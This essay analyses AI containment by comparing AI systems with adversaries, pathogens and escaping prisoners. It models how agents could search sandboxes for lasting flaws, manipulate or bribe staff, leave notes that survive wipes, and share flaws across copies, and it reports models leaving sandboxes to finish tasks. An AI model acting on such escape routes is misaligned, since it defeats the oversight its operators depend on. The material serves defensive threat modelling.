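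Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but if the players' accounts are true, even a single release refutes the claim that a determined gatekeeper can always say no. The experiment also gave one person sole power to open the box, which a sensible laboratory would avoid. In ordinary use, inattention may be the more pressing problem, since users of Anthropic's coding agent approved nearly all its requests without lengthy persuasion.

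In *The El Chapo model of AI containment*, Chris Said (2023) answers people who ask how software trapped in a computer could do much damage. He points to crime bosses who kept power by sending orders out of prison. Lucky Luciano controlled New York's harbour from his cell, and El Chapo led the Sinaloa cartel through surrogates and bribed nearly everyone in the prison. Said adds that El Chapo could talk to only a few outsiders and had no internet access, whereas anyone online can start a conversation with an AI model.

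However, El Chapo was already running a cartel when he arrived, while an AI model has no gang outside to help it. In Said's scenario, the AI gets its power from a company that lets it manage money and physical security, and it uses these to bribe or threaten a worker. The comparison supports the conclusion that the more authority a company gives an AI, the less it matters how well the software is contained. Said offers the gangsters as an existence proof and says he doesn't know how likely the scenario is.

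### Would wider access tempt almost any system?

The argument behind these examples has three steps. Wider access would help a capable system achieve almost any goal. The system can model the barrier that denies it this access. Its attempts to get through will therefore concentrate where the barrier is weak.

Philosophers call the claim about access "instrumental convergence". Nick Bostrom argues that things such as survival and resources make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes a shorter version from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

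In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) proves part of this. Let *L*(*A*) be the set of gambles over outcomes that an agent can still choose from after taking option *A*. If *L*(*A*) contains everything in *L*(*B*), the best gamble in *L*(*A*) is at least as good as the best in *L*(*B*), whatever the agent wants. If an AI agent could leave its sandbox without penalty and still do everything it could do inside, leaving would therefore be at least as good for it as staying.

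Leaving usually has a downside, as Tarsney concedes of real choices in general. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of finishing its task inside the sandbox and a 90% chance with outside access. Its operators notice an attempt to leave with probability *d* and end the run if they do, while an unnoticed attempt always works. An agent that tries to leave then finishes its task with probability 0.9 × (1 − *d*), which is higher than 0.6 only if *d* is below one third. A reliable alarm can therefore remove the incentive to leave without any change to the sandbox itself. The agent has to know about the alarm to be deterred, although a hidden one may still catch it.

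Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will prefer. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes and have two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that is content with nine of the ten outcomes will choose the first option and rule out the bad one, because it is then certain to succeed instead of having an 11/12 chance. An agent that wants exactly one outcome will choose the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance instead of 1/9. Someone who knows nothing about a system's goals therefore cannot always tell which kind of access it would value more. Tarsney thinks prediction becomes easier when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, but a coding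 agent is not usually in that position.

An agent also will not necessarily do what would be useful to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He applies the same point to a well-known theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They showed that most ways of shuffling the rewards an agent attaches to different states favour keeping options open, and so avoiding shutdown. But an agent acts on the values it has, whatever most shuffled versions of them would favour.

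Thorstad illustrates the difficulty by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as different ways of counting sheep. The same theorem then implies that the agent will tend to enter Dreamland, because it contains more options. Either engineers can make an agent safe by telling it about Dreamland, or counting options is a poor guide to what agents want.

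These are good criticisms of the claim Thorstad is attacking, that AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. But an agent that doesn't seek that much power may still break containment for a small gain. Anthropic has seen models leave a sandbox to finish an assigned task. Training could also encourage this. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that gaining power often produces results that developers reward, so if they penalise only the cases they notice, they may end up rewarding power-seeking that is harder to detect.

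The theory therefore supports a tendency of unknown strength. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends a version of instrumental convergence, concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive but not its size is not enough to make a prediction. Only observation can show how often systems act on the incentive.

### From knowing the barrier to finding its weak point

The claim that a system can represent its barrier is easier to accept, at least for general knowledge of how such barriers work. Babcock and colleagues hoped that researchers could control everything a contained AI learned. They suggested withholding manuals for its hardware and software, along with books on psychology and salesmanship. Developers have since trained their models on much of the internet, which contains all of these. An operator can still keep the details of a particular sandbox private, but an agent learns one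 of them when it receives an error message after a blocked connection.

Attempts are less certain to concentrate at the weakest point, because that requires the system to compare several routes or keep trying after the first one fails. A system that is only trying to finish its task has no reason to survey the whole barrier and may stop at the first gap that works. On this weaker version of the argument, breaches concentrate at gaps that are easy to find from wherever the task has led the system. This still differs from what the laboratory record suggests, because a gap that staff open once a year can matter as much as one they open every day. How much a search adds to the risk depends on how many routes the system can try and the resources each attempt takes.

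### A prediction or a design rule

"Treat the system as an adversary" can be a prediction or a design rule. The prediction is that the system will look for gaps and change its approach when somebody closes one. The design rule is that engineers should build the barrier as if the system will do this, whether or not they expect it to. Similarly, a bank can require two employees to open the vault together without expecting either of them to steal.

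Babcock and colleagues base their threat model on the theory of subgoals, but add that even if the theory is false, it may still serve as an upper bound on the difficulty of the problem. Anderson and Needham end by making a similar suggestion about ordinary engineering, that assuming the computer is "thoroughly wicked" may help people design systems that survive bad luck.

Evidence that models seldom try to escape counts against the prediction. It doesn't refute the rule, but it does affect how much the rule is worth. Let *p* be the probability that a system acts as an opponent, *L* the loss that a precaution would then prevent, and *C* the precaution's cost. On that benefit alone, the precaution is worth buying if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. With *p* at 1%, a $10,000 safeguard is worth buying if it would prevent a loss of more than $1 million. If good evidence reduced *p* to one in 100,000,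 the loss would have to exceed $1 billion.

Besides costing money, treating an AI as an adversary can misdirect researchers' attention. Wiener considered and rejected the same rule for scientists, that they should always act so that even a malicious nature could not mislead them. A physicist who thought like a police detective would spend his time guarding against tricks nobody was going to play. AI researchers who read every odd result as deceit could easily make the same mistake and overlook a software bug. But Wiener relied on the fact that physicists had never caught nature actively resisting them, and the people who contain AI systems have caught those systems doing so.

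Babcock and colleagues try to keep the burden of containment in proportion by dividing it into grades. The strictest might limit an AI to a few yes-or-no answers, shuffled before anyone reads them. They expect a competitive developer would refuse such limits to avoid falling behind, so they also describe lighter grades that use firewalls and virtual machines. This seems a sensible way to apply the rule, although it gives up the full upper bound for most systems.

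Even the heaviest grade is an upper bound only on how hard something is to contain. A container built to hold an adversary still needs an ordinary safety review, because measures against an opponent can make accidents worse. If the designers keep an alarm secret, for example, an engineer who doesn't know about it can't notice that it has stopped working.

### Does software need motives to be an opponent?

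Many people dislike the adversary analogy because it attributes motives to software. In their view, a language model computes an output and doesn't resent confinement as a prisoner does or have loyalties as a spy does. The worry is reasonable, and Wiener shared a form of it. He thought that words such as "life", "purpose" and "soul" were grossly inadequate for precise scientific thinking, and that whether a machine is alive depends on how one chooses to use the word.

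The adversary analogy requires only a system whose behaviour changes when the barrier changes, in ways that tend to get past it. A chess program will take an undefended queen without bearing anyone ill will. The *Non-adversarial principle* entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an AI as a search through possible strategies for one that achieves a task. If some of the strategies that work involve getting past the barrier, a wide enough search will find them, even if the AI has no desire for freedom.

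However, this reply limits what the analogy can predict. Responsiveness to the barrier is enough to predict that a system will look for gaps and switch routes, but to predict bluffing, we must also assume that the system represents what its observers believe and has some use for misleading them.

### Should anyone be running it?

Yudkowsky also gives a reason to be unhappy with containment altogether. He argues in Arbital's entry that people choose every computation they run, so they should not run one that is searching for ways to outwit them. Containing such a search is like building a toaster with a heating element and then adding a small refrigerator to cool the toast. A plan to let an AI search for an escape and trust that it finds none depends on the designers having thought of everything the search might try.

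Arbital still recommends disconnecting a new AI from the internet, as a fallback. Nuclear power stations have concrete shells in case the core melts down, but operators don't allow a meltdown just because the shell is there. A related test is to consider what an AI would do if it suddenly became all-powerful. If it would cause a disaster, people are safe from it now only because it is weak.

Nobody yet knows how to build a system that reliably meets this standard. An AI built to keep its off-switch may still try to prevent people from pressing it, and one built to accept shutdown whenever people want it may try to change what they want. The principle is more immediately useful for interpreting alarms. On Yudkowsky's view, an attempted escape is a failure even when a barrier stops it, and the operators should find out which of their assumptions about the system was wrong before they run it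 again.

### What follows for the five questions

An adversarial AI system is likely to breach containment at the weakest point it has found, even if little traffic passes through that point. A forgotten permission on an old server therefore deserves as much attention as the connection everybody uses. Inspectors who check each part of the barrier in proportion to its daily use, as a pathogen laboratory might, would tend to miss the forgotten permission.

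Extra barriers help less than multiplying the odds of breaching each one would suggest, because one skill may defeat several of them. For example, two virtual machines from the same supplier could share a flaw. Babcock and colleagues therefore advise combining different kinds of barrier rather than using several of one kind. They also put alarms in the outer layers, so that an AI that breaks through an inner layer might be detected before it can take advantage of the breach.

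Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the system can tell it is being tested. Running more tests of the same kind will not help, whereas in the laboratory a larger sample gives a better answer. This prediction is much less certain for a system that responds to barriers but does not model its observers.

If an AI is treated as an adversary, staff are a possible escape route as well as a source of mistakes, because an adversary may persuade, bribe or threaten them. Babcock and colleagues add that an employee might deliberately release an AI for ideological reasons. They also note that only a few people need to deal with a dangerous AI directly, so its developer can screen and train them carefully. The AI could then direct all its cleverness at those few people. Companies that sell AI agents to the public cannot use this defence.

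When a repair closes one route, an adversary can be expected to try another. Satellite television companies faced adversaries like this. Anderson and Needham describe attackers who blocked the message cancelling an unpaid subscription on one system, revived cancelled cards with a stolen key on another, and recorded encrypted programmes on a third to unlock later. Together such attacks cost the industry hundreds of millions of pounds. Repairs are worth making, since each one closes a route and may leave only harder ones. But a month without a breach after a repair could mean either that the barrier now holds or that the adversary has not yet found the next gap.

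## Do barriers fail at random, or at the point an opponent finds?

An engineer who thinks of an AI system as a pathogen estimates the risk of a breach by multiplying the barriers' failure rates, which usually gives a very small number. If the engineer thinks of it as an adversary, the estimate depends on how likely it is that a way out exists and how soon the system will find it. For the same sandbox, the second estimate can easily be thirty times the first.

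### Barriers that fail by chance

Suppose a hazard must pass *n* barriers to get out. On any one occasion, such as a day in a laboratory or one run of an AI agent, the barriers fail with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ. If they fail independently, the probability that they all fail together is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

and the chance that this happens at least once in *N* occasions is

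1 − (1 − *P*)ᴺ

because (1 − *P*)ᴺ is the chance that it never happens.

If three barriers each fail 1% of the time, independently of one another, all three will fail on one occasion in a million. Over 1,000 occasions the chance of a breach is about 0.1%, and a fourth equally reliable barrier would cut it to 0.001%. Layering is attractive because a laboratory can combine mediocre barriers into excellent protection.

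The calculation assumes that one barrier's failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail, that earlier occasions don't affect later ones, and that failure rates stay constant. It also counts every joint failure as a breach, which overstates the risk from microbes, since most laboratory lapses infect nobody.

### One cause, several failures

Even without an opponent, barriers often fail together from a shared cause, which engineers call common-cause failure. A power cut, for example, can stop a laboratory's exhaust fans and silence its alarms, and the mistake in Beijing had a similar effect. Suppose that a shared cause defeats all three barriers in the example on one occasion in 10,000. The chance of a breach over 1,000 occasions is then nearly 10%, about a hundred times the earlier figure. A fourth barrier will hardly help unless it survives the shared cause.

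A shared cause can do harm even if it only weakens the barriers. For example, three barriers might each fail with probability 9.1% on the one day in ten when there are too few staff, and 0.1% on other days. Each barrier still fails on 1% of days overall, so a manager who keeps separate records for each will see nothing unusual. But all three fail together about 75 times as often as they would if they failed independently, and the chance of a breach over 1,000 days is about 7%.

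Safety engineers have long allowed for failures that are not independent. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) describes probabilistic risk assessment, a method first developed for nuclear power plants, which calculates the chance of an accident from the ways a system's parts can fail. Analysts using it must account for outside events and human errors that affect several parts at once. So if an AI company has more breaches than it would predict by multiplying its barriers' individual failure probabilities, that alone is not a sign of an opponent.

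### Flaws that last

An intact glove can tear during use, and staff then replace it. A mistake in a sandbox's code is there on every run until someone repairs it, and running the sandbox more often doesn't add new mistakes. But another thousand runs give whatever is inside another thousand chances to find a mistake that is already there.

Let *f* be the probability that a usable chain of flaws exists, meaning a set of flaws that together lead all the way out. Let *s* be the probability that a single attempt finds the chain if there is one. The chance of a breach after *N* attempts is

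*f* × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

If *f* is 5% and *s* is 0.1%, the chance of finding a chain within 1,000 attempts is 0.05 × 0.632, or about 3.2%. More attempts can never raise it above 5%, because in the other 95% of cases no chain exists.

These inputs are only illustrative, but 5% doesn't seem too high, given the previously unknown flaws that AI systems found in 2026 and the record of the sandboxing products that Babcock and colleagues looked up.

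The formula also covers hazards that are not opponents, such as a virus that drifts through a crack that has been in a wall for years. An opponent raises *s* by looking for the crack. An agent that has found a chain of flaws, and can keep a record of it, can also use it on every later attempt, whereas a virus that has got through once is no more likely to do so again. In the example, if nobody repairs anything and at least one of the 1,000 attempts succeeds, there will be about 580 breaches on average. Noticing the first breach and quickly repairing the flaw would prevent nearly all of them. When barriers fail by chance, a second breach would be a rare coincidence, so fast detection and repair matter less.

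### When the order reverses

Searching is not always the greater danger. The table changes one input of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Chance of a breach from random failure | Chance of a breach from a lasting flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| 100,000 occasions or attempts instead of 1,000 | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| Each barrier fails 5% of the time instead of 1% | 11.8% | 3.2% |
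| A chain exists with probability 0.1% instead of 5% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| An attempt finds the chain one time in a million instead of one in a thousand | 0.1% | 0.005% |

With the original failure rates, random failure becomes a larger danger than searching after about 51,000 occasions, because accidents keep accumulating while the search runs out of flaws to find. It is also the larger danger over 1,000 occasions if each barrier fails more than about 3.2% of the time. A company with sloppy procedures can therefore gain a lot from biosafety, whatever it believes about its AI. As it prevents more ordinary lapses, a growing share of the remaining risk will come from flaws that a system can search for.

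The weakest assumption in the search formula is that *s* stays constant. A system that remembers its failures won't repeat them. If one of 1,000 routes works and the system tries each once, it is certain to find the way out, so the chance of a breach is the full 5%. A system that tries the most promising routes first will do better early on and worse later.

Failed attempts may also reveal that the system is trying to escape. Suppose monitors catch only 1% of them, but the operator permanently ends the search the first time one is caught. The chance of a breach then falls below 0.5%, no matter how long the system would have kept trying. So even monitors that miss most attempts can be very useful against a long search, provided that somebody acts on their alerts.

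### Terrorists in an event tree

Risk analysts have already had this argument over bioterrorism. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk that terrorists would release any of 28 biological agents. A National Academies committee published a review of the assessment in 2008, and one chapter, *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, explains the method, which came from reactor safety. The department built an event tree, a diagram in which each step of an attack branches into its possible outcomes, with a probability on every branch. Some of the 17 steps were decisions by the terrorists, such as which target to attack. Experts estimated how likely each choice was, and a computer then drew the choices at random, much as it would simulate a valve failing.

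The committee objected that an intelligent opponent's choices should be a result of the analysis rather than an input. If scientists discovered that one agent was far more harmful than anyone had thought, the department's estimate of the damage would rise, but its estimate of how likely terrorists were to choose that agent would stay the same. The committee also considered fixed probabilities unsuitable when terrorists can watch American defences and react to them.

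The committee also criticized the treatment of repeated attacks. If each further attack succeeds with probability λ, a group that has succeeded once will carry out an average of 1/(1 − λ) successful attacks, counting the first, before somebody stops it. For λ = 0.9 that is 10. The department's original formula gave about 1.25, and its proposed correction gave 91. The committee doubted even the correct formula, because it assumes an endless supply of attacks that are all equally likely to succeed. Any attack the authorities detected would change nearly everything in the model. The same doubt applies to a constant *s*, since an AI company that catches an attempted escape will presumably change something.

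The National Academies committee recommended that nobody use the assessment for decisions until the department had corrected it. The committee also wanted the department to use models of opponents pursuing their own objectives, but it did not reject probability or event trees.

In a reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) argued that its numbers already reflected the terrorists' intelligence, because the analysts who supplied them had considered what terrorists want and how they decide. It also thought the committee's alternatives were unrealistic because they assumed that terrorists always know which choices will do the most harm. Even the US government, with a decade of sophisticated modelling, could not always predict this. DHS argued that a useful model would need to represent the harm terrorists expected to do, about which it had even less information.

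Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, defended the use of probabilistic analysis. They accepted that terrorists may adapt to defences, and called this a major challenge, but they saw game theory and similar tools as additions to the method.

Gregory Parnell, who had chaired the committee, published an alternative with Smith and Moxley in the same year. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (2010) models a defender who invests first, an attacker who then chooses an attack, and the defender's response. The model still uses probabilities for matters such as whether anyone detects the attack and how much harm it does. Its bioterrorism example uses invented data, so it shows how to do the calculation but not whether terrorists behave that way. Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* quotes Parnell and his colleagues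 as still seeing an important role for probabilistic analysis in judging attackers' capabilities, targets' weaknesses and the consequences of attacks.

### An attacker who does research

The sharpest criticism came from *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011). Gerald Brown had also served on the committee. Ezell and colleagues had argued that probabilities for terrorism, like all probabilities, including those for natural and engineered hazards, depend on what the analyst currently knows. Brown and Cox replied that a terrorist acts on what he knows, which may include things he learns after the defender has finished the analysis.

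In their main example, an attacker has the resources for only one of two attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of succeeding and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one of them, cutting the deaths from a successful attack to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting them to 200,000. If the attacker knows only these probabilities, he will choose B. Heavy protection against B then saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while light protection against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000.

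Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. If it would (a 60% chance), he uses B. If not, he tries A. Heavy protection against B still saves 540,000 lives, but light protection against both now saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. Light protection against both is now the best defence, even though the defender has no new information about the two attacks.

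Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can research both options. He attacks only when he knows that one of them will work, so the chance of any attack falls from 100% to 72%. They call this the case with the lowest risk to the defender, which seems to be a mistake. Every attack now succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack has risen from 60% to 72%. Similarly, an AI system that can quietly probe a barrier before committing itself could make fewer visible attempts and succeed more often, so a drop in failed attempts doesn't always mean the barrier is safer.

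In another of their examples, attacks of type A have succeeded 46% of the time and type B only 11%, so the defender plans to strengthen the defences against A. But elite attackers carried out nearly all the A attacks, succeeding half the time, and the few times they tried B, they succeeded ten times out of eleven. Ordinary attackers also did better with B, succeeding 10% of the time compared with 5% for A. If the new defences push attackers from A to B, each group will succeed roughly twice as often. A company that ranks its barriers by past breaches could make the same error if its most capable models have mostly been working behind one of them.

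### Who was right about what

The critics were right about using fixed probabilities to make decisions. A fixed probability may describe how opponents behaved under the old defences, but a planner wants to know what will happen under new ones. The department replied that experts had already allowed for the terrorists' intelligence. That is a fair answer for one set of defences, but comparing that set with another would require asking the experts again.

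The department was right that opponents are not all-knowing. A model in which the attacker always picks the most damaging option sets *s* to 1 in the search formula. This gives a cautious upper limit, but it can lead a planner to spend the budget on a weakness that no real opponent would find. Ezell and colleagues were right to keep probabilities as well, since nobody can be certain what an opponent knows.

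The two positions are compatible in principle. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua explore a method in which the defender assigns probabilities to the opponent's goals, beliefs and resources, then uses them to work out what the opponent will probably do. The opponent's choice is then an output of the analysis, as the committee wanted, but it remains uncertain. According to the National Academies' 2023 report, the method may suit cases with a few opponents whom the defender knows fairly well, but would be hard to use for opportunistic terrorists. The department's analysts were still using event trees for nuclear terrorism fifteen years after the critique, according to the same report.

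An AI company is in a much better position than the department was, because it has only a few models and can run each one thousands of times. For example, it could plant a known flaw in a practice sandbox and count how often a model finds it. That would give an estimate of *s* for flaws of that kind, provided the model behaves the same way in the sandbox as it does in real use.

### More barriers, and different ones

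A fourth barrier that fails 1% of the time cuts the risk from chance failures a hundredfold, but it may reduce the risk from lasting flaws by far less. Suppose each of three barriers has a 37% chance of having a usable flaw, independently of the others. The chance that all three are flawed is then 0.37³, or about 5%, as in the example. A fourth barrier of the same kind lowers this to just under 2%, less than a threefold reduction.

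Even that depends on the barriers being different. If all three run the same software and share the same flaw, *f* is 37% instead of 5%, and adding a fourth copy leaves it unchanged. Mixing different kinds of barrier, as Babcock and colleagues advise, is therefore worth the extra maintenance.

Varied barriers help only when the system has to get past all of them. An agent with email, a web browser and access to a code library has several ways out, each with its own filter, and it needs to defeat only one of those filters. If there are ten exits and each filter independently has a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that at least one is flawed is about 40%. Removing an unnecessary exit may well do more good than adding another filter to the exit everybody uses.

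The number of attempts a system needs also depends on whether it can tell that it is making progress. Suppose each of three barriers has a flaw that the system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding on each attempt. If it can tell when it has passed a barrier, it can work on the barriers one at a time and will need about 3,000 attempts on average. If it learns nothing until it gets past all three in the same attempt, it will need about a billion. A thief who can feel each wheel of a combination lock click into place has the same advantage.

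Few real barriers completely hide a system's progress, because even a change in an error message can reveal that a step succeeded. But an operator can wipe the environment after every run, so that the system has to start again from the outermost barrier each time. This works only if the system can't leave notes somewhere the wipe doesn't reach.

### Many copies of one AI system

A company may run thousands of copies of the same model. If each copy makes one attempt, a thousand copies are about as likely to find a flaw as one copy making a thousand attempts, as long as they don't all try the same thing. If the copies can exchange messages, one that finds a flaw can tell the others. A risk that looks negligible for a single copy can therefore be substantial for all of them together, even though no copy is unusually persistent.

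The copies usually share a sandbox design too, so their risks are not independent. With one design and an *f* of 5%, there is a 95% chance that no copy can get out and a 5% chance that all of them can. If the company used a hundred independent designs of the same quality, five would be flawed on average, and the chance of at least one being flawed would be over 99%. A single, thoroughly tested design is much safer if one escape would be a catastrophe. If the company could recover from an escape and learn from it, using varied designs limits how many copies get out the same way.

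Adding copies of the same safeguard provides little extra protection for the same reason. Anthropic's automated checker misses about one overeager action in six. If a second checker had the same miss rate but its misses were independent of the first's, both would miss only about one action in 35. A copy of the first checker would tend to miss the same actions as the original.

Finally, a long period without a breach is less reassuring when the model is about to change. In the example, 1,000 failed attempts reduce the probability that a chain of flaws exists from 5% to about 1.9%. Suppose the company then installs a more capable model that would find an existing chain once in 100 attempts instead of once in 1,000. If a chain exists, the new model will almost certainly find it within its first 1,000 attempts, so the chance of a breach is also about 1.9%, compared with 1.2% for the old model.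 A sandbox's record should therefore list the models it has held, and a company should test the sandbox again before putting a stronger model inside.

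## Do escapes come from mistakes or from plans? The record of prisons

Prisons hold people who know they are confined, so their records should show how often a plan defeats a barrier. In the year to March 2026, officials in England and Wales released 192 prisoners by mistake, while only 14 prisoners escaped. The comparison depends heavily on what each number counts. Taken at face value, the numbers suggest that plans hardly ever succeed, and an AI company relying on them would spend its money on checking paperwork and very little on walls.

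### England and Wales

The Ministry of Justice's *HMPPS Annual Digest 2025-26* (2026), which covers His Majesty's Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS), counts four ways a prisoner can end up unlawfully at large.

| Type | What it means | Number | Rate | Still at large after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | Breaking out of a closed prison or getting away from an escort | 14 | 1 in 54,000 journeys with contractors' escorts | 4 |
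| Abscond | Leaving open conditions, with no barrier or guard to get past | 78 | No overall rate | 30 |
| Failure to return | Staying out after a temporary release | 51 | 1 in 7,900 temporary releases | 12 |
| Release in error | Staff free someone they should have kept | 192 | About 1 in 590 releases | No figure |

The rate for mistaken releases comes from Dame Lynne Owens's *Independent Review into Releases in Error* (2026). The government commissioned the review after a prison in Chelmsford freed a sex offender who was due for deportation.

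All 14 prisoners escaped while under escort, 11 from contractors and three from prison staff. Prisoners spend far less time under escort than inside prison, so escapes are heavily concentrated where containment is weakest, as the adversary analogy predicts. Escapes from inside prisons have not exceeded four in any year since 2004–05. Only two Category A prisoners, whose escape would be highly dangerous to the public, have escaped in 29 years.

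Mistaken releases follow the pattern the pathogen analogy predicts. Owens found them spread across the country, mostly in line with how many people each prison releases. They happen through routine errors, as when staff miscount the days of a sentence, miss an email, record the wrong court outcome or confuse two people with the same name. A single error can also free many people at once. In 2024 the rules for an early-release scheme excluded people who had breached restraining orders but did not exclude those held under a repealed version of the offence, and 38 of them went free.

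Clerical mistakes also keep some prisoners in too long, whereas escapes only let them out early. At Owens's urging, officials checked a random sample of 386 releases that nobody had yet identified as mistaken. They found two people whom prisons had freed a few days early and 14 whom prisons had held too long. An AI company could look for the same difference in its own records. Ordinary configuration mistakes should sometimes block an agent from things it needs, so if nearly all of them give it extra access instead, the company should investigate why. It would have to allow for uneven reporting, since users complain when an agent is blocked but may never notice when it has too much access.

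Two early releases in 386 is about 0.5%, three times the known rate. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06% to 1.9%, so Owens did not accept the ministry's view that it is probably below 1%.

The line between a mistake and an escape is less clear than the table suggests. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Guide to HMPPS Annual Digest 2025-26* (2026), a release counts as an error only if neither the prisoner nor a third party deliberately played a part in it. If a prisoner gets out by impersonating someone else, officials record an escape, but only if they discover the impersonation. Otherwise, the release goes into the statistics as a clerical error. An AI company that files a breach under "misconfiguration" could similarly miss the AI's part in it.

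### The United States

American figures are much patchier. Culp (2005), in *Frequency and Characteristics of Prison Escapes in the United States*, found no standardised national records, so he combined surveys with newspaper reports. He estimated that about 1.4% of prisoners escaped each year between 1988 and 1998, and that 88.5% of escapes were from minimum-security facilities. These figures are old, but the federal government's main tables, in the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Prisoners in 2023* (2025), can't replace them because they leave escapes out of the counts of admissions and releases.

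California has better recent data. The California Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's Processes and Procedures* (2024) lists 51 escapes from 2019 to 2023, in a system that held between about 92,000 and 117,000 people. That is roughly one escape for every 9,600 prisoner-years. Only one escape was from a secure prison, while seven were from minimum-security buildings outside the main prison fence and 43 were from conservation camps, where prisoners train to fight wildfires.

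Culp's rate is more than a hundred times higher than California's. Some of the difference may reflect a real decline, since Culp found that the rate was already falling, but much of it probably depends on what counts as a prison. California's figures leave out community reentry programmes, which house prisoners outside prison before their release. That could matter a lot, because 89% of the 1,458 people whom federal courts sentenced for escape between 2017 and 2021 had left a halfway house, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Escape Offenses* (2023). Only 1% of those sentenced had used or threatened force.

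None of these totals includes prisoners who tried and failed, or who made a plan and gave it up. The English count also omits prisoners whom staff recapture within 15 minutes, unless they commit an offence first. Four of California's 13 successful escapes in 2023 were missing from the department's own logs. Failed attempts may be the most useful data for someone designing a barrier, because they show how hard prisoners are looking for a way out. An AI company should be able to keep a better record, because it can log every blocked action.

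### Do mistakes matter more than plans?

The ratio of 192 to 14 leaves out most of the people who left on purpose. Absconds and failures to return are presumably mostly deliberate, and including them changes the ratio to 192 to 143. The gap was wider the previous year, at 312 to 113, partly because of the 38 releases under the faulty rules.

Deliberate escapes don't always require much planning. Bryce Peterson, a criminologist who has studied hundreds of American escapes, told Good Morning America that most are "very mundane and routine" and depend on when prisoners have a chance. By his account, most escapers resemble an AI system that exploits the first gap it finds while doing something else.

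Escapes are also rare because prisons spend so much on preventing them, so a low escape rate doesn't show what prisoners would do if the walls were removed. Open prisons give some idea. In the year to March 2026, open prisons in England and Wales had 112 absconds for every 1,000 theft offenders and 41 for every 1,000 robbers. Those were the highest rates for any type of offence, so they overstate how likely prisoners in general are to abscond. Still, it would be foolish to relax security because nobody escapes. Similarly, a sandbox that no model has escaped may be holding models that would escape a weaker one.

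Clerical errors and escapes free different kinds of prisoners. Clerical errors depend little on who the prisoner is, and Owens found that convicted and unconvicted prisoners were released by mistake in roughly the proportions in which prisons hold them. Escapers choose to leave, and a study of 503 escape incidents in 2009, summarised in the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Jeff Mellow*, linked escapes most often to a setback such as a parole refusal, a new charge or a move to higher security. Among the federal cases, 26.5% of escapers had an earlier conviction for escape or flight, compared with 10.6% of other US citizens sentenced. In AI containment, a careless setting exposes whichever model is running, but a well-hidden flaw will tend to let out the most capable one.

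People released by mistake can stay free for months without having prepared anything, because the search for them doesn't start until somebody notices the error, whereas an escape starts a manhunt. Owens describes one man who was out for nine days and committed no offence, another who was out for 174 days and committed a serious firearms offence, and a third who was out for 579 days and also reoffended. She judged 80% of the 35 cases she reviewed to be substantive, meaning that they clearly raised the risk to the public, but she had not chosen the cases to be statistically representative. The federal escapers were at large for a median of one month, and police arrested 36.2% of them for a new crime or alleged that they had committed one. No source gives comparable rates for mistaken releases, so we cannot say which kind does more harm per case.

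Mistakes do seem easier to repair, because they don't adapt when clerks start checking each other's work. According to *Releases in Error from 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2026*, English and Welsh prisons averaged 18 mistaken releases a month up to November 2025, the month after the Chelmsford case, and 8.5 a month over the next four. Officials have since added 13 cases to the year's total, but even if all 13 belonged to those last four months, the average for that period would be below 12.

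### Clinton, 2015

New York's state prisons had very few escapes in the decade before 2015. *Inmate Escape Incidents 2005-2009* (Lyons, 2010) lists two in 2005, two in 2007, none in 2008 and one in 2009. On the night of 5 June 2015, Richard Matt and David Sweat, both convicted murderers, escaped from the Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison near the Canadian border.

The state's Inspector General, Catherine Leahy Scott, published her findings a year later. According to the Rockefeller Institute's *Ten Years Later*, her investigators conducted more than 175 interviews, including some with Sweat and with the employee who had helped him. She concluded that the escape came from "chronic complacency and systemic failures".

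The two men began planning in January 2015 and quickly got help from Joyce Mitchell, a civilian supervisor in the prison's tailor shop. Mitchell had a longstanding reputation for being too close to the prisoners, according to the Inspector General's findings as reported by WTSP, a Florida television station. Her supervisor kept her in the job anyway, and testified that staff shortages and production pressures left no alternative. Mitchell became sexually involved with Matt and wrote love notes to Sweat. She brought in tools, and gate officers did not search her bag, although the rules required it.

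Gene Palmer, a veteran officer, helped the prisoners escape without knowing it. He accepted paintings from them, did them favours in return and made sure that they had adjacent cells. He also carried them meat in which Mitchell had hidden tools, unknowingly according to the Lake Oconee Breeze's *On one-year anniversary of dramatic prison break* (2016). Neither employee needed to be a committed accomplice from the start. Mitchell changed her mind at the end and failed to turn up with the getaway car, but by then the prisoners no longer needed anyone inside.

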